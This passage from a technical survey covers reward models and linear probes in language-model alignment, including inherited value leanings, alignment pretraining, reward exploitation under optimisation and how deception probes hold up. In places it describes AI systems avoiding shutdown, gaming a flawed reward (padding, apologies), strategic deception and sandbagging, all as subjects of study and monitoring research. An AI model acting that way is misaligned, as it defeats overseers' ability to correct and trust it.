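| Separate reward models, each favouring its own reference's usual answer by 0.2 | 97% | 3% |

In the first three rows, the odds of "Love" are 16 times higher for the assistant from A, whatever the reward. This makes a large difference to the probability of "Love" when the two answers have similar rewards, but almost none when one answer has a much higher reward. The direct route therefore matters most for questions where annotators have weak or divided preferences, which include many questions about values.

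In the last row, a small bias in each reward model turns a moderate leaning into an almost fixed answer. Lowering the penalty weight β reduces the reference model's relative influence, but it also amplifies any bias in the reward model. A developer who lowers β to escape the base model's leaning could therefore strengthen that leaning instead.

These numbers apply only at the exact optimum. Real training usually stops before reaching it, which tends to leave the assistant closer to the reference. The reference is also normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the values that reach the assistant by the direct route include any changes made at that stage.

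### Honesty and kindness after preference training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied what trained assistants retain from their starting model. In one example from their test, someone has baked a cake, and the prompt gives an expert's private opinion of it as one to five stars. The model chooses what the expert would say from eight phrases (four descriptions and their negations).

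The researchers then fitted a psychological theory of polite speech to these choices. The theory gives each phrase a total utility,

U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre,

where the three terms measure how informative the phrase is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The probability of choosing a phrase is proportional to exp(αU), where a larger α means more consistent choices. This is a linear reward with three hand-chosen features, fitted to a language model's choices instead of a person's.

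Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used two methods, DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, which gave eight combinations. Models trained on UltraFeedback gave more weight to information than those trained on the Anthropic data, and less to the listener's feelings. But the two models' profiles did not converge. Under both datasets and both methods, Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, and less to presentation. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training.

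In one exception, PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about 0.7 on a separate measure of how much the speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind. Each run lasted only one epoch, and both models had already been instruction-tuned. The study therefore shows that differences between starting models persist, but not how much of those differences pretraining caused.

### One geometry, different leanings

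In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that base models organise values similarly even if they lean in different directions. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as avoiding a preachy tone and giving honest feedback on creative work. They trained separate copies of four base models (two Olmo 3 and two Qwen3), each copy on a single value, and measured how this changed behaviour on all 66.

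The measurements used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If a is how strongly the model followed a value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ is how strongly it did afterwards, the effect is

(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the remaining gap, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. Computing this score for the 49 values with enough preference data gives a 49 × 66 matrix for each base model and training method.

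Training on a value increased it by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, but also changed other values. In Qwen3-8B trained with DPO, the target value rose by an average of 0.33, while other values shifted by an average of 0.18 in either direction. The worst side effect was −0.79.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects before training. They computed a vector for each value by subtracting the model's average activation on responses that oppose the value from its average on responses that support it, as some moral probing studies do. The cosine similarity between two values' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effect that training on one value had on the other. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05, so it barely predicted the side effects.

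A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The highest possible correlation is about 0.89 rather than 1, because a cosine is the same in both directions while the training effects aren't. For example, training on honesty may change tact more than training on tact changes honesty. The vectors are therefore useful for spotting likely side effects but can't replace testing.

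The pattern of cosines was very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. The matrices of training effects had an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation was about 0.91 between matrices from the same training method on different base models, but about 0.65 between matrices from different methods, even on the same base model. How training on one value affected the others apparently depended more on the method and its data than on the base model.

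This is compatible with lasting differences between base models. The cosines describe how values relate to one another, but not how much weight a model gives each one. Suppose two networks both represent agency and communion as unit vectors u and v with a cosine of 0.3, but one has the reward head θ = u + 2v and the other has θ = 2u + v. The first scores a purely communal answer 2.3 and a purely agentic one 1.6, and the second reverses these scores, so the networks rank the answers in opposite orders even though their geometry is identical. The measure of training effects also uses each model's behaviour before training as its baseline, so it mostly leaves out the model's initial leaning.

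Nobody has yet measured both the shared geometry and the inherited leanings in the same set of models. Liu and colleagues used Olmo and Qwen, while most of the evidence for inherited leanings comes from Llama and Gemma. If the shared geometry extends to Llama and Gemma, it would help researchers anticipate side effects across models, but it wouldn't make the rewards agree. It could also mean that switching to another base model doesn't avoid a harmful side effect.

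### Does preference training change only a few directions?

These leanings may survive because preference training changes only a small part of the network. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) tested this by copying activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time. On 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, this made the base model favour the preferred response more, mainly when the copied activations came from the middle layers. Copying only the four strongest components of one layer's activations had almost the same effect as copying the whole layer.

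The paper concludes that preference tuning is low-rank, meaning that it acts along only a few directions, but the evidence for this is weak. The four components summarise the tuned model's activations, not how tuning changed them from the base model. If the components contain 98.6% of the variance, as in the paper's table, it is unsurprising that they work as well as the full activations. The paper's text gives a figure of about 15%, which would make the result more impressive. The study also covers only one pair of small models.

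Studies of the weights seem to disagree about how concentrated preference-training updates are, because they measure concentration differently. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the DPO update to Tulu-3-8B has, on average, 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so it isn't confined to a few directions. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, explains that an update with nearly full rank can still be concentrated, because rank counts every direction, however weak. Stable rank accounts for strength by dividing the update's total squared size by its squared size along the strongest direction. The stable rank of a DPO update to Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.053 of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for random noise, so the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

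But this concentration has little to do with learning preferences. When Altaf randomly swapped half the preference labels, so that they carried no information, the update's stable rank was 0.055. Training on text with scrambled word order gave an even more concentrated update. We therefore can't tell from how concentrated an update is whether a model has learned anyone's values.

Behavioural tests are more informative. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits rank-64 LoRA updates into the 16 strongest directions and the rest, then adds each part to the base model separately. The strong part produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while the model with only the weak part behaved much like the base model. Combining the strong part of one training run with the weak part of another gave a model that behaved like the first run. But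 training only in the strong directions didn't recover the full result, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task, so the weaker directions also contribute.

LoRA preserves part of each weight matrix's behavior by construction. A rank-32 update to a matrix with 2,000 inputs leaves its output unchanged on at least 1,968 independent input directions. Much of what the base model computes can therefore survive preference training, including its associations between values. This fits the lasting gap between the Gemma- and Llama-based reward models, but testing whether LoRA explains the gap would require repeating that experiment with all the weights trainable.

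### Changing the pretraining data

If a base model's leanings persist through preference training, developers could try to change them during pretraining. Christian and colleagues describe work from 2025 which found that safeguards during pretraining made models less vulnerable to malicious attacks than safeguards added afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it plays the part of one. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the AI-related text in their roughly 550 billion tokens of training data. For two of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly in high-stakes situations.

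Each test question offers an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training data | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
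| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 6% on the second set shows that the model didn't just memorise answers to particular questions. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. DPO has no separate reward model, so this difference must have survived through the network's weights and the reference policy, the direct route in the formula above. The test covers short written dilemmas and doesn't show how the models would act over a long task.

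Bad examples had a less predictable effect. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI started out more misaligned than the unfiltered model, but was less misaligned after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. They report that other ways of adding such documents caused lasting harm. A base model's alignment before post-training therefore does not reliably predict its alignment afterwards.

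Developers don't have to repeat pretraining to use the method, because adding the aligned documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. In the main experiments, the average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

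## What happens when the inputs or the features change after training?

A linear head that is accurate when training ends can become inaccurate later for two reasons. In an input shift, the network stays the same but the prompts or responses change, so the head has to score feature vectors unlike those in its training data. In a feature shift, someone trains the network further, so the same text produces a different feature vector. Ordinary RLHF mainly causes input shift, because the reward model stays fixed while the assistant's responses change. Both shifts can happen together if a probe reads the activations of an assistant still in training, or if a developer moves a reward head to a newer version of its base model.

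### A perfect fit with the wrong weights

Suppose one feature measures how much useful detail a response contains and another measures its length. The true weights are (2, −1), so people like detail and dislike length. Reward is exactly linear in the features, as the theorems require. But in every training comparison, the response with one more unit of detail is also one unit longer, so all the differences between feature vectors lie along (1, 1).

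The true reward gap in these comparisons is 2 − 1 = 1. With enough data, training determines only that the two weights add up to 1, so (2, −1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−9, 10) fit equally well. A small penalty on the size of the weights, which is standard practice, selects the smallest pair, (0.5, 0.5).

| How the first response differs | Feature difference | True gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detail and longer | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
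| Longer only | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.5 |
| More detail only | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| More detail and shorter | (1, −1) | 3 | 0 |

The error in the Σ norm is zero because the two mistakes in the weights cancel on every training pair. Testing on held-out pairs of the same kind wouldn't detect the mistakes either. But when two responses are equally detailed and one is longer, the head predicts that 62% of people will prefer the longer one, while the true figure is 27%. An assistant trained against this head would learn to pad its answers.

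Coverage conditions exclude this case. The earlier theorems guarantee nothing about such a pair, because their uncertainty factor is infinite for the difference (0, 1). A few exceptions in the data would make the factor finite. If one comparison in 1,000 varied only in length, the factor would be about 32. Learning the weight on length would then take about 1,000 times as many comparisons as learning the sum of the two weights to the same precision.

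A developer could spot the gap on a scatter plot if there were only two features, but with thousands of features and fewer examples, some gaps are certain, because n examples can vary in at most n directions. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on 450 prompts whose feature vectors had between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. The prompts didn't vary in at least 3,134 independent directions, so the labels could not determine the probes' weights in those directions.

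Σ is easy to calculate for a few thousand features but hard to interpret, because many directions will have almost no variation and most of them may never matter. Such a direction matters if future responses vary along it, and the most important future responses are the ones the trained assistant will write, which don't exist yet.

### Optimisation produces its own input shift

Training an assistant changes the reward model's inputs even if users keep asking the same questions, because it makes high-scoring responses more common. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models this with a learned reward

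r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the probability that a response is acceptable, and s is a spurious feature that the preference data rewarded. Gans gives an example with one prompt, three possible responses and α = 0.6.

| Response | Base model's probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
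| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward looks excellent on the base model's own responses. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, and if we draw two different responses at random, it ranks the better one higher 92% of the time. Its only mistake is scoring C, the worst response, above the others, and the base model rarely produces C.

Gans compares the base model with the limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. The rows in between come from the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β.

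| Penalty β | Share of C | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table. Acceptability rises at first because mild optimisation replaces B with A, then falls because stronger optimisation replaces A with C.

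The reward model's accuracy on the assistant's own responses collapses well before the quality of those responses does. At β = 0.03, acceptability is near its peak, but the reward model ranks only about 10% of pairs of different responses correctly, because B has almost disappeared and most of the remaining pairs compare A with C. A developer who measured accuracy only on the base model's responses would still see 92%.

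Gans's general result explains why rare responses matter so much. Among responses with the same acceptability, the spurious feature multiplies their total probability by the average of exp((1 − α)s/β). As β shrinks, the responses with the largest s dominate this average, however rare they are. This can happen even when the features are adequate. Both q and s could be entries of φ, with true weights (1, 0), and poor coverage could still leave some weight on s.

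*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case with a real reward model, which had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The assistant persistently exploited this, and its training collapsed.

A developer can at least measure how unusual the assistant's responses have become. Miao and colleagues treat the features of the starting model's responses as a multivariate normal distribution. They measure the share of the trained assistant's responses that lie further from the center than 99% of that distribution, and suggest using this share to decide when to stop training. In Gans's example, this might flag C. But distance alone doesn't show that a response's score is wrong, since the response may be unusually good.

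Inputs can also shift without any optimisation. *reWordBench* (2025) rewrites the examples in an existing reward-model benchmark, for instance by paraphrasing them, and measures the loss in ranking accuracy. The losses were substantial across reward models and kinds of rewriting. Some rewrites left the rankings mostly intact but changed the scores drastically, which could make reinforcement learning unstable. A paraphrase that doesn't change people's preferences should move the feature vector only in directions that θ ignores, but these results indicate that it often moves the vector in other directions too.

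### Can the old comparisons be reused?

If the reward model is misspecified, the best θ for the starting model's responses is generally not the best for the current assistant's. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this without collecting new labels. If π₀ is the starting model and π the current assistant, they retrain the reward model after giving each old comparison the weight

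π(y₁ | x)·π(y₂ | x) / (π₀(y₁ | x)·π₀(y₂ | x)).

Pairs that the current assistant is likely to write then get more weight. With unlimited data, the retrained model fits the assistant's current responses as well as it can. With limited data, the error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the fit.

The first test was a toy problem with a very small reward model. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with the weights brought the policy close to the best possible result after three rounds. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, summaries produced with the method beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary RLHF. A larger reward model, rather than people, annotated the data and judged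 the summaries.

Reweighting probably explains only part of this gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent version of the assistant instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. This makes most weights nearly equal, so a pair that has become a million times less likely still counts about 99% as much as before.

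Reweighting can't help in the example with detail and length, because every old comparison lies along (1, 1). It would help most users in the candour example, where the head lacks a feature for whether the response matches the request. If the share of users who want candour fell from 80% to 20%, reweighting would reverse the head's preference and raise the average reward from −0.6 back to 0.6, though the head would still be wrong for the remaining 20%. If the reward is linear in the features and the data cover every direction, reweighting becomes unnecessary as data accumulate. The method is therefore most useful when the reward model is somewhat misspecified and the old data contain at least some comparisons like the new ones.

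### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Probes for deception show whether a failure on new data comes from the features or from the weights. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built several such probes and test datasets in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Yoo and Skapars used four of these datasets with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios that involve deception and tested it on three other situations. In the first, a model that has made an illegal insider trade reports to its manager. In the second, the model answers a direct question about the trade. In the third, a model deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging).

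The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random deceptive response as more deceptive than a random honest one. The last column is for probes trained on the same role-play labels but using only 8 to 15 directions, which the researchers selected with the help of labels from the new dataset.

| Test dataset | Probe using all features | Probe using selected directions |
|---|---|---|
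| Insider trading, direct question | 0.874 | not listed in the text |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 |

On the direct question, the ordinary probe already did well, so selecting directions had little left to improve.

Probes trained on labels from the new datasets scored 0.869 on sandbagging and above 0.93 on both insider-trading sets, using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. So deception was linearly decodable from these features in all three situations, but the weights learned from role-play were wrong for two of them. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the directions that the role-play probe relied on most, the probe transferred no better.

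The study also looked for good directions without using labels from the new data. A language model read the examples at the two ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 best-rated directions raised the score on insider-trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, but raised the score on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. The study covers only one model and one training set, so these gains may not be typical.

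von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes detect instead of dishonesty. They asked models factual questions, with a system prompt that set up either a normal assistant or a persona such as a flat-earther. They then placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed which answer was true. A further test separated truth from obedience. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

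| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate the false answer as more honest. This is probably because honesty and obedience mostly go together in the training data, as detail and length did in the example above. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The features stayed the same, but the labelled examples now varied along the direction in which truth and obedience differ.

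The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because its training data was designed for that test. The result with persona prompts is stronger evidence. Other confounders probably remain, because an older probe on Gemma 4 scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

A probe may need a new threshold even if it still ranks new examples fairly well. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, and tested them on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. AUROC fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench. A reward head used only to compare two responses avoids this problem, because a constant error in both scores cancels.

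### When the network under the head changes

In the example with detail and length, suppose the developer has since collected better comparisons and learned the true weights, (2, −1). Further training then swaps the two entries of the feature vector, which the training objective allows as long as the later layers adapt. For two equally detailed responses, the longer one's feature vector used to differ from the shorter one's by (0, 1), and now differs by (1, 0). The old head therefore scores the longer response 2 higher, when it should still score it 1 lower.

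The new features keep all the information, and the head (−1, 2) would be exactly right. More generally, if the new features are φ′ = Aφ for some invertible matrix A, the head θ′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀθ gives every text its old score, because θ′·φ′ = θ·φ. Since people labelled the texts rather than their feature vectors, the developer can refit the head without knowing A, by running the old texts through the new network.

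Fine-tuning can also change the features of some inputs but not others. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) found that fine-tuning a whole image model works well on images like the training ones, but can do worse than training only a linear head on frozen features when the images are very different. This can happen in a simple linear network, where an input x has features Bx and score v·Bx. A training step on x changes B by a multiple of vxᵀ, so an input at right angles to all the training inputs keeps its old features. Meanwhile, the head v adapts to the new features of the training inputs, but the network still applies it to the old features of unfamiliar inputs.

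A random initial head makes this worse, since its large early errors cause large changes to the features. The 2022 paper's remedy is to fit the head on frozen features before fine-tuning everything. Across ten benchmarks with shifted data, this improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Developers of reward models often start from a random head, as CRISP did, so the same precaution may be worthwhile for them.

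Another approach, proposed in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), is to restrict how far reward training can change the hidden states so that reward models generalise better. The text-generation penalty mentioned earlier serves a similar purpose. It can preserve useful pretrained features that the comparisons don't test, along with the base model's leanings.

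### Do heads carry over to updated models?

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes for four safety-related properties on two instruction-tuned models, then updated the models and applied the unchanged probes to the same texts. After quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, it fell that much in 43% of cases, and about one case in seven ended below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for requests that a model should refuse were the most durable.

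Most of the damage was reversible. Probes retrained on the updated activations regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new vectors to the old ones, which amounts to estimating A⁻¹ in the formula above. All 111 probes that needed repair met the target of recovering half the loss or reaching an AUROC of 0.70. That target is low, but even the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

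Tsatsos found much less damage from heavier training. Probes from four base models kept their accuracy on the developers' instruction-tuned versions and on versions trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°. The choice of concept may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since Duan also used XSTest for the refusal probe, which was the most durable probe in that study.

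A rotation of the features that hardly affects a test on ordinary prompts could still matter under optimisation. Suppose a reward head scores responses by feature a and gives feature b no weight, and training then rotates the two features by 30°. The old head now computes 0.87a − 0.5b. If b barely varies among the test prompts, the ranking is almost unchanged. But an assistant trained to maximise this score could keep lowering b to raise it, without improving its responses. So a probe that transfers well is weak evidence that a reward head can be transferred safely.

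Refitting a probe after further training doesn't always restore its full accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list that assigned a task to each of several names, and trained probes to decode the task of one name. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe from the starting checkpoint fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half the loss, with accuracy falling to 79.2%. The information that the refitted probe missed may have become harder to decode linearly or may have disappeared, and the experiment doesn't show which. Further training can also improve the features. In another model, supervised fine-tuning raised probe accuracy on the same task from 78.7% to 95.3%.

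How well a head transfers also depends on where it reads the features. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared how models represent a text's authorship before and after post-training. Probes on the text's own tokens changed little, but probes at the final position, where the model forms its answer, transferred only partially. In a small check of 12 cases, Duan similarly found larger losses for probes on responses than for probes on prompts. Reward heads usually read the end of a response, so they may transfer less well than most of these probes. Averaging over the response's tokens might help them transfer better, and Li and colleagues also found it more accurate.

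Some probes keep working through a large part of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to forecast how well a model would do on benchmarks. One trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. The AUROC of a probe that used LoRA fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, so making a probe more adaptable doesn't necessarily make it last longer.

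### Old labels, new labels or new features

When a head starts to fail, a developer can find out what it needs by separating the two shifts.

1. Run the old labelled texts through the current network and refit the head. If accuracy on held-out old texts returns to its previous level, the feature shift was reversible and the old labels are enough.
2. If it doesn't return, try a non-linear head on the same vectors, since the information may still be present.
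3. If the refitted head works on old texts but not on new ones, label some of the new texts and train a head on those. If this works, as it did for Yoo and Skapars, the features are adequate for the new texts and the old labels didn't determine the right weights.

New labels can't help if further training has merged features that people care about separately, for example if the network now represents only the sum of detail and length. The developer then has to go back to the earlier network or train the current one to distinguish the two again.

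The third test also has to include the assistant's latest responses. Retraining on its own errors can help, as the caption experiments showed, but every new head gives the assistant a new target, and further optimisation can move its responses in directions that the latest labels don't cover. A developer who keeps training the assistant therefore has to keep collecting labels, even if the features are perfect and never change.

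## Can inadequate features be detected and repaired?

New labels can't supply a missing feature, so when a head trained on pretrained features keeps failing, its developer needs to know whether the features are the cause before paying for more labels. Several tests can help, but each can miss the problem, and all depend on the labels being right. The available repairs require more human effort or additional assumptions.

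### Comparing heads on the same labels

The most direct test, described earlier, fits a linear head, a non-linear head and a fully fine-tuned network to the same comparisons. In the candour example, where people like candour only if they asked for it, a linear head on the two features matches 73% of choices, while a non-linear head can match 88%. The gap shows that the information is present but not linearly decodable.

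But the test compares averages, so it can miss a fault that affects few prompts. If 1% of users hadn't asked for candour, instead of 20%, the linear head would match 87.3% of choices and the non-linear head 88.1%. Ordinary variation between training runs can hide that 0.8-point difference, but the linear head would still pick the wrong response for every user in that 1%.

Equal scores don't show that the features are adequate either. All three models read the same text, so none of them can use information that the annotators had but the text leaves out, such as who was asking.

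### Looking for errors that cluster

A developer can also test where the errors fall. For each held-out comparison, the residual is 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 if not, minus the probability the head gave to the first response being chosen. If the head is right, residuals average zero within any group of prompts the developer defines in advance.

In the candour example, the head's average residual is +0.15 on prompts where the user asked for candour and −0.61 on the rest. These cancel in the overall average, but if the developer knows which group to check, 20 comparisons are more than enough to detect the error. Among 20 users who didn't ask for candour, the head predicts that about 15 will choose the candid response, but only about 2 will.

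Developers usually don't know which group to check. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) suggests training a classifier to predict where large residuals occur. Developers could also sort the comparisons by topic and test each topic, but with 100 topics and a 5% significance threshold, about five will look faulty by chance even if the head is perfect. Any topic that looks faulty therefore needs to be checked again on fresh comparisons.

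Gaikwad also suggests flagging prompts on which two separately trained preference models disagree. This would fail in the candour example if both models used the same two features, because each would learn a weight of about 0.99 on candour and they would agree on every wrong answer. Disagreement can reveal a missing feature only if the models use different features, for instance from different base models.

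A cluster of errors can come from missing features or from poor coverage of the training data. To tell which, a developer can refit the head with more comparisons from the cluster and check whether it gets worse elsewhere. If it does, that suggests missing features, as in the candour example, where any weight that suits one group is wrong for the other.

### Can any weights explain what people do?

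Robotics researchers have turned this idea into a formal test. A robot that learns from people usually assumes that some weighting of its features matches what they want. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate how well the best weighting explains a person's behaviour, along with the weights themselves. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a movement x is proportional to

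exp(−β·θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) contains the movement's features, θ·Φ(x) is its cost, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows that cost. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the cheapest movement. Doubling θ has the same effect as doubling β, so the researchers fix the length of θ at 1 to make values of β comparable. If every θ needs a low β, no weighting explains the demonstration, and the robot can stop and ask for help or ignore the input.

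Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features measured efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | Was it among the features? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights with high β in 10 of 12 cases |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for all weights |
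| The same, from another starting position | No | In some cases, high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, correct from all 12 |

The third row is a false negative. From the new position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so a feature the robot had could substitute for the one it lacked. Other people moved without regard to the laptop, and including their paths lowered β again. In the last row, people lowered the cup gradually, but the optimal path under the robot's features drops it to the table at once, so good demonstrations looked like poor ones.

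The researchers then tested a faster version in which another 12 people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. This version compares the force of each push with the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount. If a push used more force than necessary, it probably had some other purpose, so the robot learns less from it. When people were correcting something outside the robot's features, this lowered regret compared with learning fully from every push (p = 0.001). When the features were adequate, it made no significant difference. The method protects the robot's existing weights, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

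In the Bradley-Terry model, β corresponds to the length of θ. The pooled candour data give a weight of 0.99, which could mean that a feature is missing or that people have a mild preference for candour. Fitting the two groups separately gives weights of 2 and −2. Each group's choices look much more consistent, but in opposite directions. This points to a missing feature rather than careless annotators. The developer still has to find the right way to split the data.

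The test is harder to use with a language model's features. A head with 2,048 weights can perfectly fit any 2,000 comparisons whose difference vectors are linearly independent, so even random choices would appear well explained. Bobu and colleagues warn that richer sets of features make such false explanations more likely, and their experiments used only a few features. With a language model, researchers would have to estimate β from held-out comparisons and use a training set much larger than the number of features.

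### When the labels are wrong

All these tests compare a model's predictions with human labels, so a head that reproduces wrong labels passes them. Gaikwad studies this problem, which comes from faulty feedback rather than faulty features. In the paper's setup, two possible worlds have true rewards that differ only on a share α of prompts. On those prompts, a label favours the truly better response with probability ½ + b in one world and ½ − b in the other. On all other prompts, a label is equally likely to favour either response.

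The first bound says that after n comparisons, any learner's regret in the worse of the two worlds is at least

(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4b·artanh(2b) ≈ 8b².

Here γ is the average reward at stake on the affected prompts. The second bound assumes that some source points out which prompts are affected. The learner then needs at most about

log(γ/η) / (2αb²)

prompts to bring its regret down to η. Suppose 1% of prompts are affected, b is 0.1, and the target is 1% of γ. The first bound rules out success with fewer than about 4,000 comparisons. The second promises it after about 23,000 prompts, only 230 of which need labels.

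In the paper's online abstract, Gaikwad says that a learner without such a source needs exponentially many samples, but the theorem doesn't show this. The exponential is the rate at which the lower bound on regret shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and both bounds give a number of prompts proportional to 1/(αb²). The source instead reduces the number of labels needed, since the learner can skip the 99% of prompts that are unaffected.

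There is also a more serious problem. Suppose each affected prompt has two responses, A and B, and b is 0.1.

| World | Better response | Label favours the better response | Label favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 60% | 60% |
| Second | B | 40% | 60% |

The labels look identical in both worlds, so the learner can't tell from any number of them which response is better, even if it knows which prompts are affected. The proof of the second bound avoids this problem by counting how often the labels favour the truly better response, but the learner can't observe that count. The source therefore has to come with judgements the developer can trust, such as those of experts who review the flagged prompts. If each judgement has at least a 60% chance of being right, and the same answer applies to all the affected prompts, a majority vote over 230 judgements has at most a 1% chance of being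 wrong.

Affected prompts are hard to find when they are rare. If α, the share of prompts affected, is 1%, then a detector that catches 90% of the affected prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the others is correct in only about 15% of its flags. Gaikwad proposes simulations of these effects but reports no results from them.

### Learning people's features before their reward

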